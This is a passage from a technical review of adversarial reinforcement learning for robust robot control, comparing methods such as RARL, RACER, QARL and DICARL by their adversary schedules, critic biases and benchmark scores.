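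Wu and colleagues plotted 50,000 randomly chosen states that a protagonist visited on Walker-Run, a task that rewards a two-legged robot for running. Each point shows the torso's height, its uprightness and the robot's forward speed. Under RARL, the points were widely scattered, and in many of them the torso was low and tilted and the robot was barely moving. Under their own method, RACER, the points formed a compact cluster of upright, moving states.

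The plot shows that the RARL protagonist fell often, but it doesn't show that falling prevented it from learning. Poor learning could instead have caused the falls, since a robot that has learned less falls more. The comparison also lacks a plot for a protagonist trained without an adversary.

### How the learning signal disappears

A policy gradient provides little learning signal when every action leads to nearly the same return. In the earlier pole model, suppose the adversary always pushes the pole further over at half the protagonist's strength (W = 1.5), so a pole at rest is recoverable up to a lean of 0.15 radians. The protagonist earns 1 point per step of 0.04 seconds, for at most 1,000 steps, and the episode ends at a lean of 0.2 radians. The table, calculated for this reference, compares a full push in the right direction at the first step with a full push in the wrong direction,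 assuming perfect play afterwards.

| Initial lean | Return after the right push | Return after the wrong push | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 (recoverable) | 1,000 | 10 | 990 |
| 0.18 (beyond recovery) | 9 | 3 | 6 |

When the pole leans 0.12 radians, the choice of action determines the outcome of the episode, but at 0.18 radians a good choice only delays the fall by 6 steps. An adversary that quickly pushes the pole beyond recovery therefore fills the batch with states where good and bad actions earn almost the same return.

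Recoverable states can also carry little information if the protagonist is unlikely to play well afterwards. Suppose a robot earns 1 if it makes the k correct choices in a row needed to stay up, and 0 otherwise. If it makes each choice correctly with probability p, a correct first choice raises its expected return from 0 to pᵏ⁻¹. A stronger adversary forces more corrections, which raises k and shrinks this gain. This example is the report's own.

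| Correct choices needed | Value of a correct first choice, p = 0.5 | Episodes per success, p = 0.5 | Value of a correct first choice, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 32 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 1,024 | 0.39 |
| 20 | 0.000002 | about 1 million | 0.14 |

With k = 20, a protagonist that guesses will almost never see a success, while one that is right 90% of the time succeeds in about one episode in eight. An adversary that is useless for training a beginner can therefore still help a trained protagonist learn. The example exaggerates the problem for tasks that reward every step a robot stays upright, because falling slightly later then earns slightly more. It fits better when reward comes only after sustained success, as when the robot must stay upright long enough to start running.

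### Adversaries that build unsolvable tasks

The same problem appears when the adversary designs the task instead of pushing the robot. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) trained an adversary to build mazes by placing the protagonist, a goal and obstacles. When they rewarded the adversary only for lowering the protagonist's return, it learned to build mazes with unreachable goals.

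Once the goal is unreachable, every route gives the protagonist zero return, so its policy gradient is zero, and the adversary cannot push the return any lower. If the adversary can always wall off the goal, this is a Nash equilibrium, because neither player can gain by changing its policy. A protagonist that can solve every solvable maze then has the same worst-case return as one that never moves, so the max-min objective does not favour the capable one.

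The protagonists trained in this way learned little. Dennis and colleagues tested them on two difficult mazes designed by hand, with ten trials for each of five seeds. These protagonists solved 10% of trials in one maze and none in the other, while protagonists trained on random mazes solved none in either. Using populations of protagonists and adversaries did not help the protagonists solve longer mazes during training. Dennis and colleagues' own method, PAIRED, reached 40% and 18% by rewarding the adversary only for mazes in which a second agent outperformed the protagonist.

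They also ran a test closer to RARL, on a one-legged hopping robot. The adversary added a torque at every joint, and its limit rose from a tenth of the protagonist's strength to the protagonist's full strength over 300 iterations. At full strength, the adversary made the task unsolvable, and the protagonist's reward fell to zero for the rest of training, despite 300 iterations of practice against weaker adversaries. We would expect this result from the pole model, because an adversary that acts on the same joints with equal strength can cancel any torque it predicts.

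### Two critics and the minimum rule

Many algorithms, including SAC, improve the policy by following a critic's predictions. The critic learns partly from its own estimates, because its target for an action is the reward received plus the slightly discounted estimate of the next state's value. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) showed in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* that this leads to overestimation, as the policy shifts towards actions that the critic rates too highly and these errors then enter later targets.

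Their remedy was to train two critics and use the lower estimate. With a discount factor of 0.99, the target becomes

y = r + 0.99 × min(Q₁, Q₂),

where Q₁ and Q₂ are the two estimates for the next state and action. SAC adds a small bonus for random actions, omitted here. The lower estimate may be too low, but Fujimoto and colleagues considered this much less harmful, because a policy avoids actions that look bad and so does not spread the error.

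The minimum of two numbers equals their average minus half the gap between them. When the target uses the lower of two critics' predictions, greater disagreement therefore lowers it, even if their average is correct. If the true value is 100, predictions of 99 and 101 give a target of 99, while predictions of 90 and 110 give 90.

This bias grows as it carries over from one target to the next. Suppose the critics always differ by 0.2, but their average would otherwise be correct. The rule then takes 0.1 off each next-state value, and the estimates eventually become 9.9 too low (calculated for this reference). In the Control Suite, where each step earns at most 1 point, the highest possible discounted return is about 100.

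A uniform bias would do little harm, because it would lower the estimated values of all actions equally and leave their order unchanged. The policy changes when the critics disagree more about some actions than others. Fujimoto and colleagues saw this as an advantage, because the rule favours states with reliable estimates and so makes policy updates safer. Under attack, the rule could also keep the protagonist away from the unstable states in which it needs practice.

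Wu and colleagues argue that the adversary makes the estimates more uncertain, so the critics disagree and the minimum rule produces persistent underestimation. But uncertainty alone does not make two critics disagree. Both learn from the same buffer and targets, so a noisy target shifts both estimates in the same direction. *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (2021) concludes that highly correlated critics produce no underestimation. If the critics' errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the minimum is on average 0.56σ too low when the errors are independent, but only 0.18σ too low when their correlation is 0.9 (calculated for this reference). Disagreement is most likely where data are scarce and each critic has to extrapolate. A dominant adversary could create this scarcity by keeping the protagonist away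 from successful states.

### How RACER changes the adversary and the critics

RACER addresses both problems. It builds on QARL, a method from 2023 that limits the adversary on a schedule. In RACER, the adversary no longer receives exactly the opposite of the protagonist's reward r, but

−(r + R(s)),

where R(s) measures the risk in state s. It is a weighted sum of how far certain quantities have passed their safety thresholds. On Walker-Run, risk rises when the torso drops below a height of 1.2, when uprightness falls below 1 or when speed exceeds 2. The weights adjust during training.

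Wu and colleagues describe this term as a way of weakening attacks when the robot is already in danger. But the formula penalises the adversary for the robot's state, whether or not the adversary is pushing. The penalty can therefore discourage the adversary from driving the robot into danger. However, if the robot is lying on the ground and no push can change its posture, the penalty is the same for a hard push as for a gentle one.

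The effect also depends on the weights. If every weight is 1, a fallen robot with a torso height of 0.6, an uprightness of 0.3 and no speed has a risk of 1.3, so the adversary earns −1.3 per step when the protagonist's reward is zero. The adversary earns at worst −1 from an upright robot within all the thresholds, so it does better by leaving the robot on its feet. If every weight is 0.1, the adversary earns −0.13 from the fallen robot and again gains by toppling one that runs well (calculated for this reference).

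In the earlier five-seed comparison on Walker-Run, stronger attacks in risky states destabilised training. Weaker attacks in those states gave substantially higher returns and less variation between runs than either stronger attacks or an adversary that ignored risk. This is better evidence than the plot of visited states, because the experimenters changed the adversary's behaviour and observed the effect on learning, but it covers only one task.

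RACER also adds a penalty on disagreement to the critics' training loss:

λ × average of (Q₁ − Q₂)² / 4S.

Here S is the average size of the estimates, which is meant to keep the penalty comparable between tasks, and λ sets the penalty's strength. RACER uses λ = 0.0001 for both players' critics and keeps the minimum rule.

### What the scores show

Wu and colleagues trained each method for 200 alternating iterations with five seeds on four modified Control Suite tasks. They then froze the protagonist and trained a new adversary against it. The exception was SAC, whose scores come from ordinary training without an adversary. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the return.

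| Method | Walker-Run | Hopper-Stand | Cheetah-Run | Cartpole-Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC (no adversary) | 260.9 ± 55.8 | 119.1 ± 159.8 | 275.0 ± 62.0 | 498.5 ± 0.3 |
| RARL | 257.7 ± 50.3 | 153.4 ± 111.5 | 268.1 ± 52.0 | 497.8 ± 1.2 |
| QARL | 253.5 ± 46.6 | 145.3 ± 196.2 | 292.9 ± 42.1 | 498.3 ± 0.6 |
| RACER | 299.9 ± 46.7 | 190.1 ± 190.7 | 310.1 ± 27.0 | 498.5 ± 0.3 |

RACER had the highest mean on every task, but the differences are uncertain. Its lead over RARL on Walker-Run is 42 points, about 1.4 times the standard error of the difference (calculated for this reference), so chance could easily explain it. On Hopper-Stand, RACER's standard deviation is as large as its mean. RACER also scored higher than two other adversarial methods, but their training adversaries shared the protagonist's action space, so the comparison is less direct.

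RARL did not collapse on any of these tasks. On Walker-Run, it scored almost as high against a newly trained adversary as SAC did without one. Any effect the fallen states had on its training data did not stop it from learning to run about as well as SAC.

Cartpole-Balance is the task most like the pendulums on which Zhai and colleagues saw RARL fail, but Wu and colleagues limited the adversary's force there to 0.005, compared with 1.0 on the other tasks. They say they set lower limits in highly sensitive environments to prevent the protagonist's policy from collapsing completely. Under the 0.005 limit, all four methods in the table scored close to the maximum of 500, so the experiment cannot show whether RACER would prevent the collapse that a stronger adversary causes.

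In ablations on all four tasks, removing either of RACER's changes lowered performance, and removing both lowered it most. The risk term mainly sped up early learning, while the critic penalty mainly reduced variation between runs. Adding RACER's changes to RARL and to the Langevin method of Kamalaruban and colleagues also improved both methods on Cheetah-Run.

### Whether critic disagreement causes the instability

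Adversarial disturbance training can become unstable even without critics, as it did in the 2020 linear example. In algorithms such as SAC, disagreement between critics could therefore be at most an additional cause of instability.

Wu and colleagues recorded the average gap between the two critics throughout training. The gap stayed smaller and steadier under RACER than under QARL, and RACER's robustness scores were higher. But RACER also changes the adversary, which could reduce the gap by improving the data. A gap between critics does not by itself prove underestimation, so a direct test of their explanation would also compare the critics' estimates with the policy's actual returns, as Fujimoto and colleagues did.

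Penalising disagreement between critics can also help when there is no adversary. In *Efficient Continuous Control with Double Actors and Regularized Critics*, Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2021) found that the minimum rule caused underestimation in ordinary training on a simulated walker. They added a similar penalty to a method with two policies and two critics. Removing the penalty lowered performance on HalfCheetah, although too large a penalty could make the value estimates unstable. So if the same kind of penalty helps under attack, that does not show that the adversary caused the disagreement.

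RACER's penalty may also be too weak to have much effect. The ordinary training loss, (Q₁ − y)² + (Q₂ − y)², already penalises disagreement because both critics have the same target. For any y, this loss is at least (Q₁ − Q₂)²/2, so the added penalty is at most λ/(2S) times as large. With λ = 0.0001 and estimates of around 50, which fit a robot earning half a point per step, the penalty is at most about a millionth of the ordinary loss (calculated for this reference). Lyu and colleagues used a weight of 0.005 and did not divide by the size of the estimates.

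If the code follows the published formula, such a small term should hardly affect the gap between the critics. It would still change the course of each run slightly, much as a new random seed would. The results for different values of λ look consistent with this. They are mean returns over a range of physical conditions, such as different masses and friction, with no adversary present.

| λ | Walker-Run | Hopper-Stand | Cheetah-Run | Cartpole-Balance |
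|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 213.6 ± 47.8 | 93.0 ± 131.1 | 232.9 ± 34.9 | 295.1 ± 28.1 |
| 0.00001 | 238.5 ± 55.5 | 67.0 ± 62.5 | 231.9 ± 33.5 | 293.5 ± 23.1 |
| 0.0001 | 263.5 ± 46.2 | 131.8 ± 143.5 | 240.8 ± 20.9 | 301.5 ± 35.7 |
| 0.001 | 205.2 ± 56.2 | 88.1 ± 57.5 | 220.6 ± 20.5 | 285.5 ± 16.3 |
| 0.01 | 216.2 ± 48.6 | 122.0 ± 33.5 | 240.2 ± 26.4 | 298.0 ± 36.3 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that a moderate penalty of around 0.0001 works best. But on all four tasks, a penalty of 0.001 gives a lower mean than no penalty, and 0.01 gives a higher one. If disagreement caused the instability and the penalty reduced it, the means would probably change more smoothly as the penalty increased. With five seeds and such large standard deviations, random variation could plausibly explain much of the difference.

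Measuring the gap between the two critics at several adversary strengths, including zero, would test the proposed cause more directly. A further test would keep the adversary the same but replace the minimum in the target with the average of the two critics. This would remove the underestimation caused by their disagreement, though it could bring back the overestimation that the minimum was meant to prevent. If the estimates were then close to the actual returns but training remained just as unstable, the minimum rule would not be the main cause.

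## Limiting and scheduling the adversary's strength

An experimenter can also restrict how hard, how often or how cleverly the adversary acts, without changing its reward. The restriction can stay fixed or loosen as training goes on. Loosening it gradually helps only if a trained protagonist can cope with the final adversary. Otherwise the protagonist fails even after practising against weaker versions, as Dennis and colleagues' hopping robot did.

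### Sharing the protagonist's motor

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, limit the adversary with a single number α between 0 and 1. The adversary has no force of its own and acts only through the protagonist's actuators. In the probabilistic version, its action replaces the protagonist's with probability α at each step. In the noisy version, the robot executes the mixture

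(1 − α)a + αw,

where a is the protagonist's action and w is the adversary's. They compare the probabilistic version to a sudden push and the noisy version to a constant force, such as the extra weight of a robot that is heavier than its model.

The same α can mean quite different dangers. Suppose that in the pole model both players can choose any push up to the motor's limit U. In the noisy version the protagonist controls (1 − α)U and the adversary αU, so the pole is recoverable if

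|z| < (1 − 2α)U/ω².

Recovery becomes impossible at α = 0.5. A stronger motor does not change this, because it strengthens both players. In the probabilistic version, the adversary occasionally controls the whole motor. With U = 3, ω² = 10 and steps of 0.04 seconds, six adversary steps in a row push even a perfectly balanced pole beyond recovery. The table was calculated for this report.

| α | Noisy version: largest recoverable z | Probabilistic version: chance of six adversary steps in a row within 1,000 steps |
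|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.0015% |
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.09% |
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 5% |
| 0.3 | 0.12 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0 | over 99.9% |

The true risk is higher than the last column indicates, because several shorter runs close together can also topple the pole. The noisy task therefore has a sharp limit, while the probabilistic task gradually becomes hopeless.

The probabilistic version is easier to solve in theory. Only one player's action takes effect at each step, so the expected outcome is (1 − α) times the value of a plus α times the value of w. Neither player's best choice depends on the other's at that step, and neither gains by being unpredictable. Tessler and colleagues prove that a deterministic policy can be optimal in this version. In the noisy version, the two actions combine, and the best policy may have to be random.

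They also prove that an alternating method solves the probabilistic game when the number of states is finite. In each round, the protagonist finds its best reply, and the adversary then moves a fraction η of the way towards its best immediate reply. With a discount factor of 0.99, each round multiplies the guaranteed error by at most 1 − 0.01η. Halving the error takes up to 69 rounds if η = 1 and up to about 690 if η = 0.1 (calculated for this reference). The guarantee requires exact calculations, so they describe the neural-network version as a heuristic.

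That version builds on DDPG. Tessler and colleagues trained it on Hopper with α between 0.01 and 0.2, using five seeds per setting, and tested the policies without an adversary on robots with unfamiliar masses. The probabilistic variant did best with α between 0.1 and 0.15. The noisy variant showed no clear pattern, and slight changes to its settings could change its performance radically. With α = 0.1 and no further tuning, both variants beat ordinary DDPG on most of the other robots, even without disturbances.

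InvertedPendulum was an exception, where the probabilistic version did worse than ordinary training. Tessler and colleagues suggest that settings tuned on Hopper may not suit the pendulum, or that too large an α prevents the protagonist from solving the task. In the pole model, an adversary with α = 0.1 would seldom topple a well-controlled pole, which suggests that the protagonist failed to learn. But the model may understate the danger, because the simulated task ends at a lean of 0.2 radians and its motor may be strong enough for a single step by the adversary to do much more damage than in the model.

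In another experiment relevant to the problem of spoiled data, they let the protagonist act alone while collecting data but still trained it for the game with an adversary. The noisy version kept nearly all its benefit, so its improvement did not depend on episodes in which the adversary acted. The probabilistic version improved only when the adversary acted during training.

A fixed α does not change as the protagonist improves, so the adversary stays limited until training ends. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that their approach cannot handle every kind of worst case. For example, a walker trained this way never experiences a push on its torso that its own motors could not reproduce.

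### Acting less often

In *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Seita and colleagues, 2019), the adversary takes full control of a simulated racing car for one step after every ten of the protagonist's. In the pole model, one hostile step moves a balanced pole to z = 0.04, which the protagonist can correct in two steps (calculated for this reference). A car is similarly hard to crash in one step. Pan and colleagues note that forcing a crash takes many deliberate actions in the same direction, so the adversary has to plan across its turns.

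They also kept the adversary out of the first 550,000 steps, because a protagonist that faced it too early earned no reward. By step 500,000, the share of random exploratory actions had fallen to 2%, and they allowed another 50,000 steps for learning to settle. They timed the adversary's entry only by step count, so it would have started at step 550,000 even if the protagonist still could not drive.

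Their tests measured the penalty for crashing or getting stuck, so scores closer to zero are better. All the policies below use an ensemble of ten value estimates. In the last row, the protagonist also avoids actions on which the estimates disagree, while the adversary seeks out those actions.

| Training | Undisturbed test | Random actions | Trained adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbances | −0.90 | −1.1 | −2.5 |
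| Random actions | −0.10 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| Adversary | −0.30 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Adversary, with disagreement terms | −0.08 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

An adversary that acts only once every ten steps can evidently still teach the protagonist something that random actions do not. Every disturbed run used this rate, so the comparison cannot show that it is the right one. The test adversary also acted once every ten steps, so the scores provide little evidence about more frequent attacks.

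### Learning less often

An experimenter can instead slow the adversary's learning and leave its actions unrestricted. Tessler and colleagues tried 2, 5, 10 and 20 protagonist updates per adversary update, and settled on ten for the probabilistic version and one for the noisy version. When they gave the adversary more updates than the protagonist, performance fell, although in their theory the probabilistic version should do equally well either way. The protagonist may have had too few updates, or the stronger adversary may have driven it quickly to a poor policy. Huang and colleagues' merging car failed under a similar ratio of three adversary updates to each protagonist update.

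These results contrast with the wind game, where a faster adversary kept the protagonist closer to equilibrium. In that game, a protagonist that learns ten times faster than its adversary can swing about three times as far from equilibrium as one that learns at the adversary's speed (calculated for this reference). A slow adversary gives the protagonist time to learn its task but may make later cycling worse. In principle, slow learning does not limit how strong the adversary eventually becomes, but if training ends early, the protagonist may have faced only a half-trained opponent.

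### Raising the force on a timetable

Curriculum adversarial training (CAT), which Sheng and colleagues proposed in 2022, raises the adversary's strength on a preset schedule. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, by Reddi, Tölle and colleagues, includes a version of CAT as a baseline. In that version, the adversary has no force for the first 40 of 200 iterations. The limit on its force then rises linearly to full strength at iteration 160 and stays there. The adversary calculates each attack by gradient descent on the protagonist's action rather than with a neural network.

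The schedule does not depend on the protagonist's progress, so the adversary reaches full strength at iteration 160 even if the robot is still falling over. If the schedule is too slow, the protagonist has little time left to practise against the full-strength adversary. This version leaves it 40 iterations.

Wu and colleagues retested CAT in 2026, and it scored below plain RARL on all four of their tasks. The table compares their results with the earlier ones. Each number is the mean return against a new adversary trained to defeat the finished policy.

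| Task | RARL, Reddi and colleagues | CAT, Reddi and colleagues | RARL, Wu and colleagues | CAT, Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-Run | 308 | 282 | 258 | 229 |
| Hopper-Stand | 168 | 177 | 153 | 144 |
| Cheetah-Run | 316 | 317 | 268 | 193 |
| Cartpole-Balance | 493 | 494 | 498 | 301 |

In the 2026 results, chance could explain the gaps on Walker-Run and Hopper-Stand, which are at most 1.2 times their standard errors. The gap on Cheetah-Run is about three times its standard error, and the one on Cartpole-Balance about twenty times (calculated for this reference).

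The fall in CAT's score on Cartpole-Balance from 494 to 301 is odd, because Wu and colleagues worked from the earlier study's code and settings. The type of attack may explain it. CAT's adversary alters the protagonist's own actions, whereas RARL's pushes the pole with a force of at most 0.005. If the final test adversary also altered the actions, CAT's policies faced a much harder test. The score for Kamalaruban and colleagues' Langevin method, whose adversary acts the same way in both studies, also fell, from 490 to 238, while scores for the methods with a separate force stayed close to 498. The re-test is therefore weak evidence against preset schedules in general, though neither study gives much reason to prefer CAT's schedule to plain RARL.

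### Making the adversary less clever

An adversary that pushes at full force does less harm if it pushes at random. Reddi and colleagues' method, QARL, starts with a partly random adversary and gradually makes it more deliberate. It rewards the adversary for entropy, a measure of randomness that is highest when all actions are equally likely, and reduces the weight of this reward as training proceeds.

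For a single state, let J(w) be the protagonist's expected return if the adversary takes action w, and let ν(w) be the probability of that action. The entropy is −Σ ν(w) ln ν(w). If the temperature τ sets how much entropy is worth, the adversary minimises

Σ ν(w) [ J(w) + τ ln ν(w) ].

At the minimum, shifting a little probability from one action to another cannot lower this sum. Its derivative with respect to ν(w), which is J(w) + τ ln ν(w) + τ, must therefore be the same for every action. Since the probabilities add up to 1, this gives

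ν(w) = exp(−J(w)/τ) / Σ exp(−J(w′)/τ),

where the sum runs over all actions w′. This formula is called a softmax, and for continuous actions an integral replaces the sum. Suppose a hard push would leave the protagonist with a return of 40 and a gentle one with 50. The adversary then chooses the hard push with these probabilities (calculated for this reference):

| Temperature τ | Probability of the hard push |
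|---|---|
| 100 | 52% |
| 10 | 73% |
| 1 | 99.995% |

When the temperature τ is very high, the adversary acts almost at random, and as τ approaches zero it always chooses the most damaging action. If the protagonist has an entropy term too, the solution is a quantal response equilibrium, in which players make mistakes, but costly ones less often. As both temperatures approach zero, the solution becomes a Nash equilibrium.

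### How QARL lowers the temperature

QARL draws the adversary's temperature from a gamma distribution, a family of distributions over positive numbers. In each iteration, it samples several temperatures and trains first the adversary and then the protagonist at each of them. Both policies receive the temperature as an input. QARL then moves the distribution as far as possible towards a target close to zero, subject to two conditions:

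- The protagonist's expected return at the new temperatures must be at least ξ.
- The new distribution must not differ from the old one by more than ε, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

The protagonist's return against the current adversary therefore determines whether the adversary gets stronger. Reddi and colleagues set the return threshold ξ very low, at 5 on Hopper-Hop and 40 on Cheetah-Run. The finished policies earned 46 and 340 on these tasks against a new adversary, so the adversary stops improving only when the protagonist fails almost completely. On Hopper-Hop, the temperature fell while the return was above 5 and stayed level or rose while it was below.

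With ε = 0.5, the first update can lower the mean temperature from 0.050 to about 0.043. About a dozen unobstructed updates would bring it to the target of 0.001, so a run of 200 iterations has plenty of time for pauses (calculated for this reference).

In theory QARL begins with a completely random adversary, but a temperature of 0.05 is already low. If two actions lead to returns that differ by 0.05, the softmax formula makes the more damaging one 2.7 times as likely. If the returns differ by 0.5, it is about 22,000 times as likely. The early adversary is therefore nearly random only where a single action hardly changes the return. On an unstable system that is close to being unrecoverable, it could choose its actions as deliberately as RARL's adversary once its network has learned which push does the damage.

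Both settings can be too low or too high. On Cheetah-Run, Reddi and colleagues measured the mean return across robots with different masses and friction. It was 265 with the threshold ξ set to 20 and 267 with ξ = 30. It fell to 234 with ξ = 5, which let the adversary improve too fast, and to 233 with ξ = 100, which stopped the curriculum from progressing. Ordinary SAC earned 230 without any adversary, so a badly chosen threshold removed almost all the benefit of training with one. A threshold that is too high also leaves the adversary weaker at the end of training than the designer wanted.

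A large ε hurt performance more on Cartpole-Swingup-Sparse, where a cart has to swing a pole up and earns no reward until the pole is upright. The mean return across different masses was 184 with ε = 0.5 but zero with ε = 0.7 or 1.0. Reddi and colleagues explain that at these higher values the adversary's behaviour changes too abruptly for the protagonist to adapt.

### What QARL gained

Reddi and colleagues compared six methods on 15 Control Suite tasks with ten seeds each. One of them, Force-Curriculum, applies QARL's automatic rule to the adversary's force limit instead of its temperature. The table shows mean returns against a newly trained adversary on six of the tasks and omits the Langevin method.

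| Task | SAC | RARL | CAT | Force-Curriculum | QARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole-Swingup-Sparse | 188 | 47 | 2 | 67 | 203 |
| Pendulum-Swingup | 217 | 262 | 255 | 254 | 216 |
| Hopper-Hop | 42 | 40 | 26 | 14 | 46 |
| Walker-Run | 329 | 308 | 282 | 297 | 336 |
| Cheetah-Run | 312 | 316 | 317 | 307 | 340 |
| Quadruped-Run | 341 | 283 | 110 | 300 | 359 |

By this report's count, QARL had the highest mean on 11 of the 15 tasks, though it led by two points or less on four of them. It made the largest difference on Cartpole-Swingup-Sparse, where the sparse reward makes it easy for an adversary to remove the learning signal. On that task, the protagonist performed far worse with RARL and CAT than when trained without an adversary, and slightly better with QARL.

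QARL also did well in a maze where a four-legged robot had to cross a windy area to reach its goal. RARL settled on a poor policy. The QARL robot learned to anchor itself with one leg while the others moved it forward, and it could withstand wind four times as strong as in training.

Across robots with altered masses and friction, the reported average robustness gain over SAC was 48.7% for QARL, 11.7% for CAT and 10.1% for RARL. These averages give heavy weight to tasks with tiny scores. On Hopper-Stand, QARL raised the return from 4 to 12 out of a possible 500, which counts as a 200% gain. QARL's median gain over the 15 tasks is about 26% (calculated for this reference from the rounded scores).

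Later results support QARL less strongly. On Hopper-Stand, it beat RARL by 289 to 168 in the original study, but when Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison with five seeds, it scored 145 to RARL's 153. QARL's results also varied within the original study. On Hopper-Hop, what appear to be the same settings gave a robustness score of 43 in the main comparison and 28 in the tests of individual settings, both above RARL's 23.

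Force-Curriculum should test whether limiting the adversary's cleverness works better than limiting its force. It was the only adversarial method less robust than SAC on average, by 3.3%. Oddly, on a task where the robot swings a ball into a cup, it scored 476 against a new adversary but only 63 without one. On Cartpole-Swingup, it scored 367 against one and 163 without. This may be because its protagonist receives the force limit as an input. The limit is usually high by the end of training, so the protagonist may have forgotten how to act when the input indicates no force. The robustness tests also had no adversary, so their results may be weak evidence about force schedules.

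QARL still needed a fixed limit on the adversary's force. Reddi and colleagues set the low limit that Wu and colleagues later used for the cart and pole, and an even lower one, 0.0005, for Acrobot, a two-link pendulum with a motor only at the middle joint. If the curriculum finishes, the final adversary is fully rational, but it is also very weak on the machines where an adversary has the greatest advantage.

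### Adjusting the adversary to its effect

Some methods measure the effect of disturbances and adjust the adversary's strength accordingly. Wu and colleagues describe one by Liu, Kuang and Wang (2024), in which an adaptive coefficient sets the strength of attacks on the protagonist's actions. *LiRA* (Kobayashi, 2024) applied the idea to a real robot, where an excessive disturbance can break the hardware as well as disrupt training.

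LiRA learns a model that predicts the next state and reward, and uses it to plan the robot's actions. The adversary is trained to make these predictions fail instead of lowering the return directly. It chooses its disturbance without access to the robot's current action, because Kobayashi thought that access would make it too strong. A penalty also pulls the adversary's disturbances towards ordinary background noise.

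LiRA sets the adversary's strength by comparing a prediction made with knowledge of the disturbance to one made without it. A large gap between them means that the hidden disturbance makes the robot's world much harder to predict. The experimenter chooses the largest acceptable gap, and an automatically adjusted weight in the training loss keeps the gap within that limit. This is a form of light robustness, which means getting as much robustness as possible within an acceptable loss of performance. In simulation, the disturbances stayed weak while the robot performed poorly and became stronger as it learned, without a preset schedule.

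A very small permitted gap would make the adversary little more than background noise, while a very large one would bring back the risks of unrestricted adversarial training. The maximum disturbance is set separately and stays fixed throughout.

In the real-world test, a four-legged robot learned, without a simulator and from less than two hours of data, to adapt its gait to external forces. The forces during training were virtual, and a control model made the robot yield to them as if something had pushed it. Kobayashi reports that fully adversarial learning would have carried a high risk of malfunction on this robot.

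LiRA deliberately keeps its adversary weaker than the fixed maximum in some conditions. In the simulations, the adversary's level was lower where the system was more sensitive to disturbances. This keeps training stable, but the robot practises least against strong disturbances in the conditions where they would do the most harm.

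## Changing what the adversary is rewarded for

Force limits and schedules restrain the adversary, but in RARL its reward is still the exact negative of the protagonist's. Several researchers have instead taken the penalty on disturbance energy from H-infinity control, or a constraint derived from it, and added it to training with adversarial disturbances.

### Why a free push goes to the limit

Suppose that in some state a push of size w raises the protagonist's eventual cost by gw, where g is the harm done by one unit of force. An adversary rewarded only for that harm pushes at its limit, however small g is. If it also pays η² per unit of squared force, it maximises

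gw − η²w²,

which is largest at w = g/(2η²). The push is now proportional to the harm it does. The table, calculated for this reference, assumes a force limit of 5.

| Harm per unit of force, g | Push with no charge | Push with η² = 0.1 | Push with η² = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The linear-quadratic games described earlier already include this penalty, as does the linear version of RARL in *Model-Free μ Synthesis via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The name RARL therefore refers to two games that give the adversary quite different incentives.

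Penalising the adversary for using force may not protect a policy early in training, however. The penalty removes hard pushes where they would achieve little, but the adversary may still use full force when the pole is already leaning, which is when a push does most harm. The penalty weight η² also has to suit the task. If it is too low, the adversary pushes at its limit almost everywhere, and if it is too high, the adversary hardly pushes at all.

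### The dissipation inequality

Control theory has another way to use the same energy account. Instead of charging the adversary, the designer requires that the system never store more energy than the disturbance supplies. Let F(s) be the energy stored in state s, which is never negative. Let w be the disturbance, r the output that the designer wants to keep small, and s′ the next state. The dissipation inequality is

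F(s′) − F(s) ≤ ½(λ²‖w‖ − ‖r‖),

where ‖·‖ is the size of a signal and λ limits the gain. This is the form that Zhai and colleagues use, while H-infinity control normally squares both sizes.

A hanging pole satisfies an inequality of this kind because only a push can add to its swing, and friction keeps taking energy out. An upright pole needs a controller to satisfy it, because without one its lean grows even when nobody pushes it.

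Adding up the inequality over an episode shows why it guarantees robustness. The changes in F cancel except for the first and last, which leaves

Σ‖r‖ ≤ λ²Σ‖w‖ + 2F(start) − 2F(end).

Since F(end) cannot be negative, the last term can only lower the bound. A system that starts at rest with no stored energy therefore produces at most λ² units of output per unit of disturbance. F is a Lyapunov function, the standard tool for proving stability.

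### How DICARL constrains both players

Zhai and colleagues built this inequality into RARL and named the result DICARL (dissipation-inequation-constraint-based adversarial reinforcement learning). They measure how far each recorded step violates the constraint:

Δ = F(s′, a′) − F(s, a) + ½(‖r‖ − λ²‖w‖).

Here a and a′ are the protagonist's present and next actions, and r is the task's reward. A positive Δ means stored energy rose by more than the inequality allows. If G is the usual estimate of improvement in the protagonist's return, the protagonist maximises G − αΔ and the adversary maximises −G − αΔ. The two players still have opposite goals for G, but both objectives now penalise violations of the inequality, weighted by the Lagrange multiplier α.

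Nobody knows the right F for a walking robot, so a third network, the Lyapunov network, learns it from data. Each iteration of DICARL works as follows:

1. Run both players and record the states, actions, disturbances and rewards.
2. Estimate the advantage of each action, which is how much better it turned out than the policy's average.
3. Update the protagonist, and fit the Lyapunov network to the advantage estimates.
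4. Choose the next actions again with the updated protagonist.
5. Update the adversary while the Lyapunov network stays fixed.

DICARL, as published, sets the multiplier α at the start and never changes it. A full Lagrangian method would raise α while the constraint is violated. With α fixed, DICARL discourages violations at a constant rate but does not rule them out.

### What DICARL achieved

In their main test, Zhai and colleagues counted how many of the 100 mass combinations from the force-limit sweep each method could handle while failing in under 2% of episodes. Every method used PPO, with shared settings and the same number of simulation steps.

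| Method | InvertedPendulum | InvertedDoublePendulum | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no adversary | 59.2 | 36.3 | 66.7 | 14.6 |
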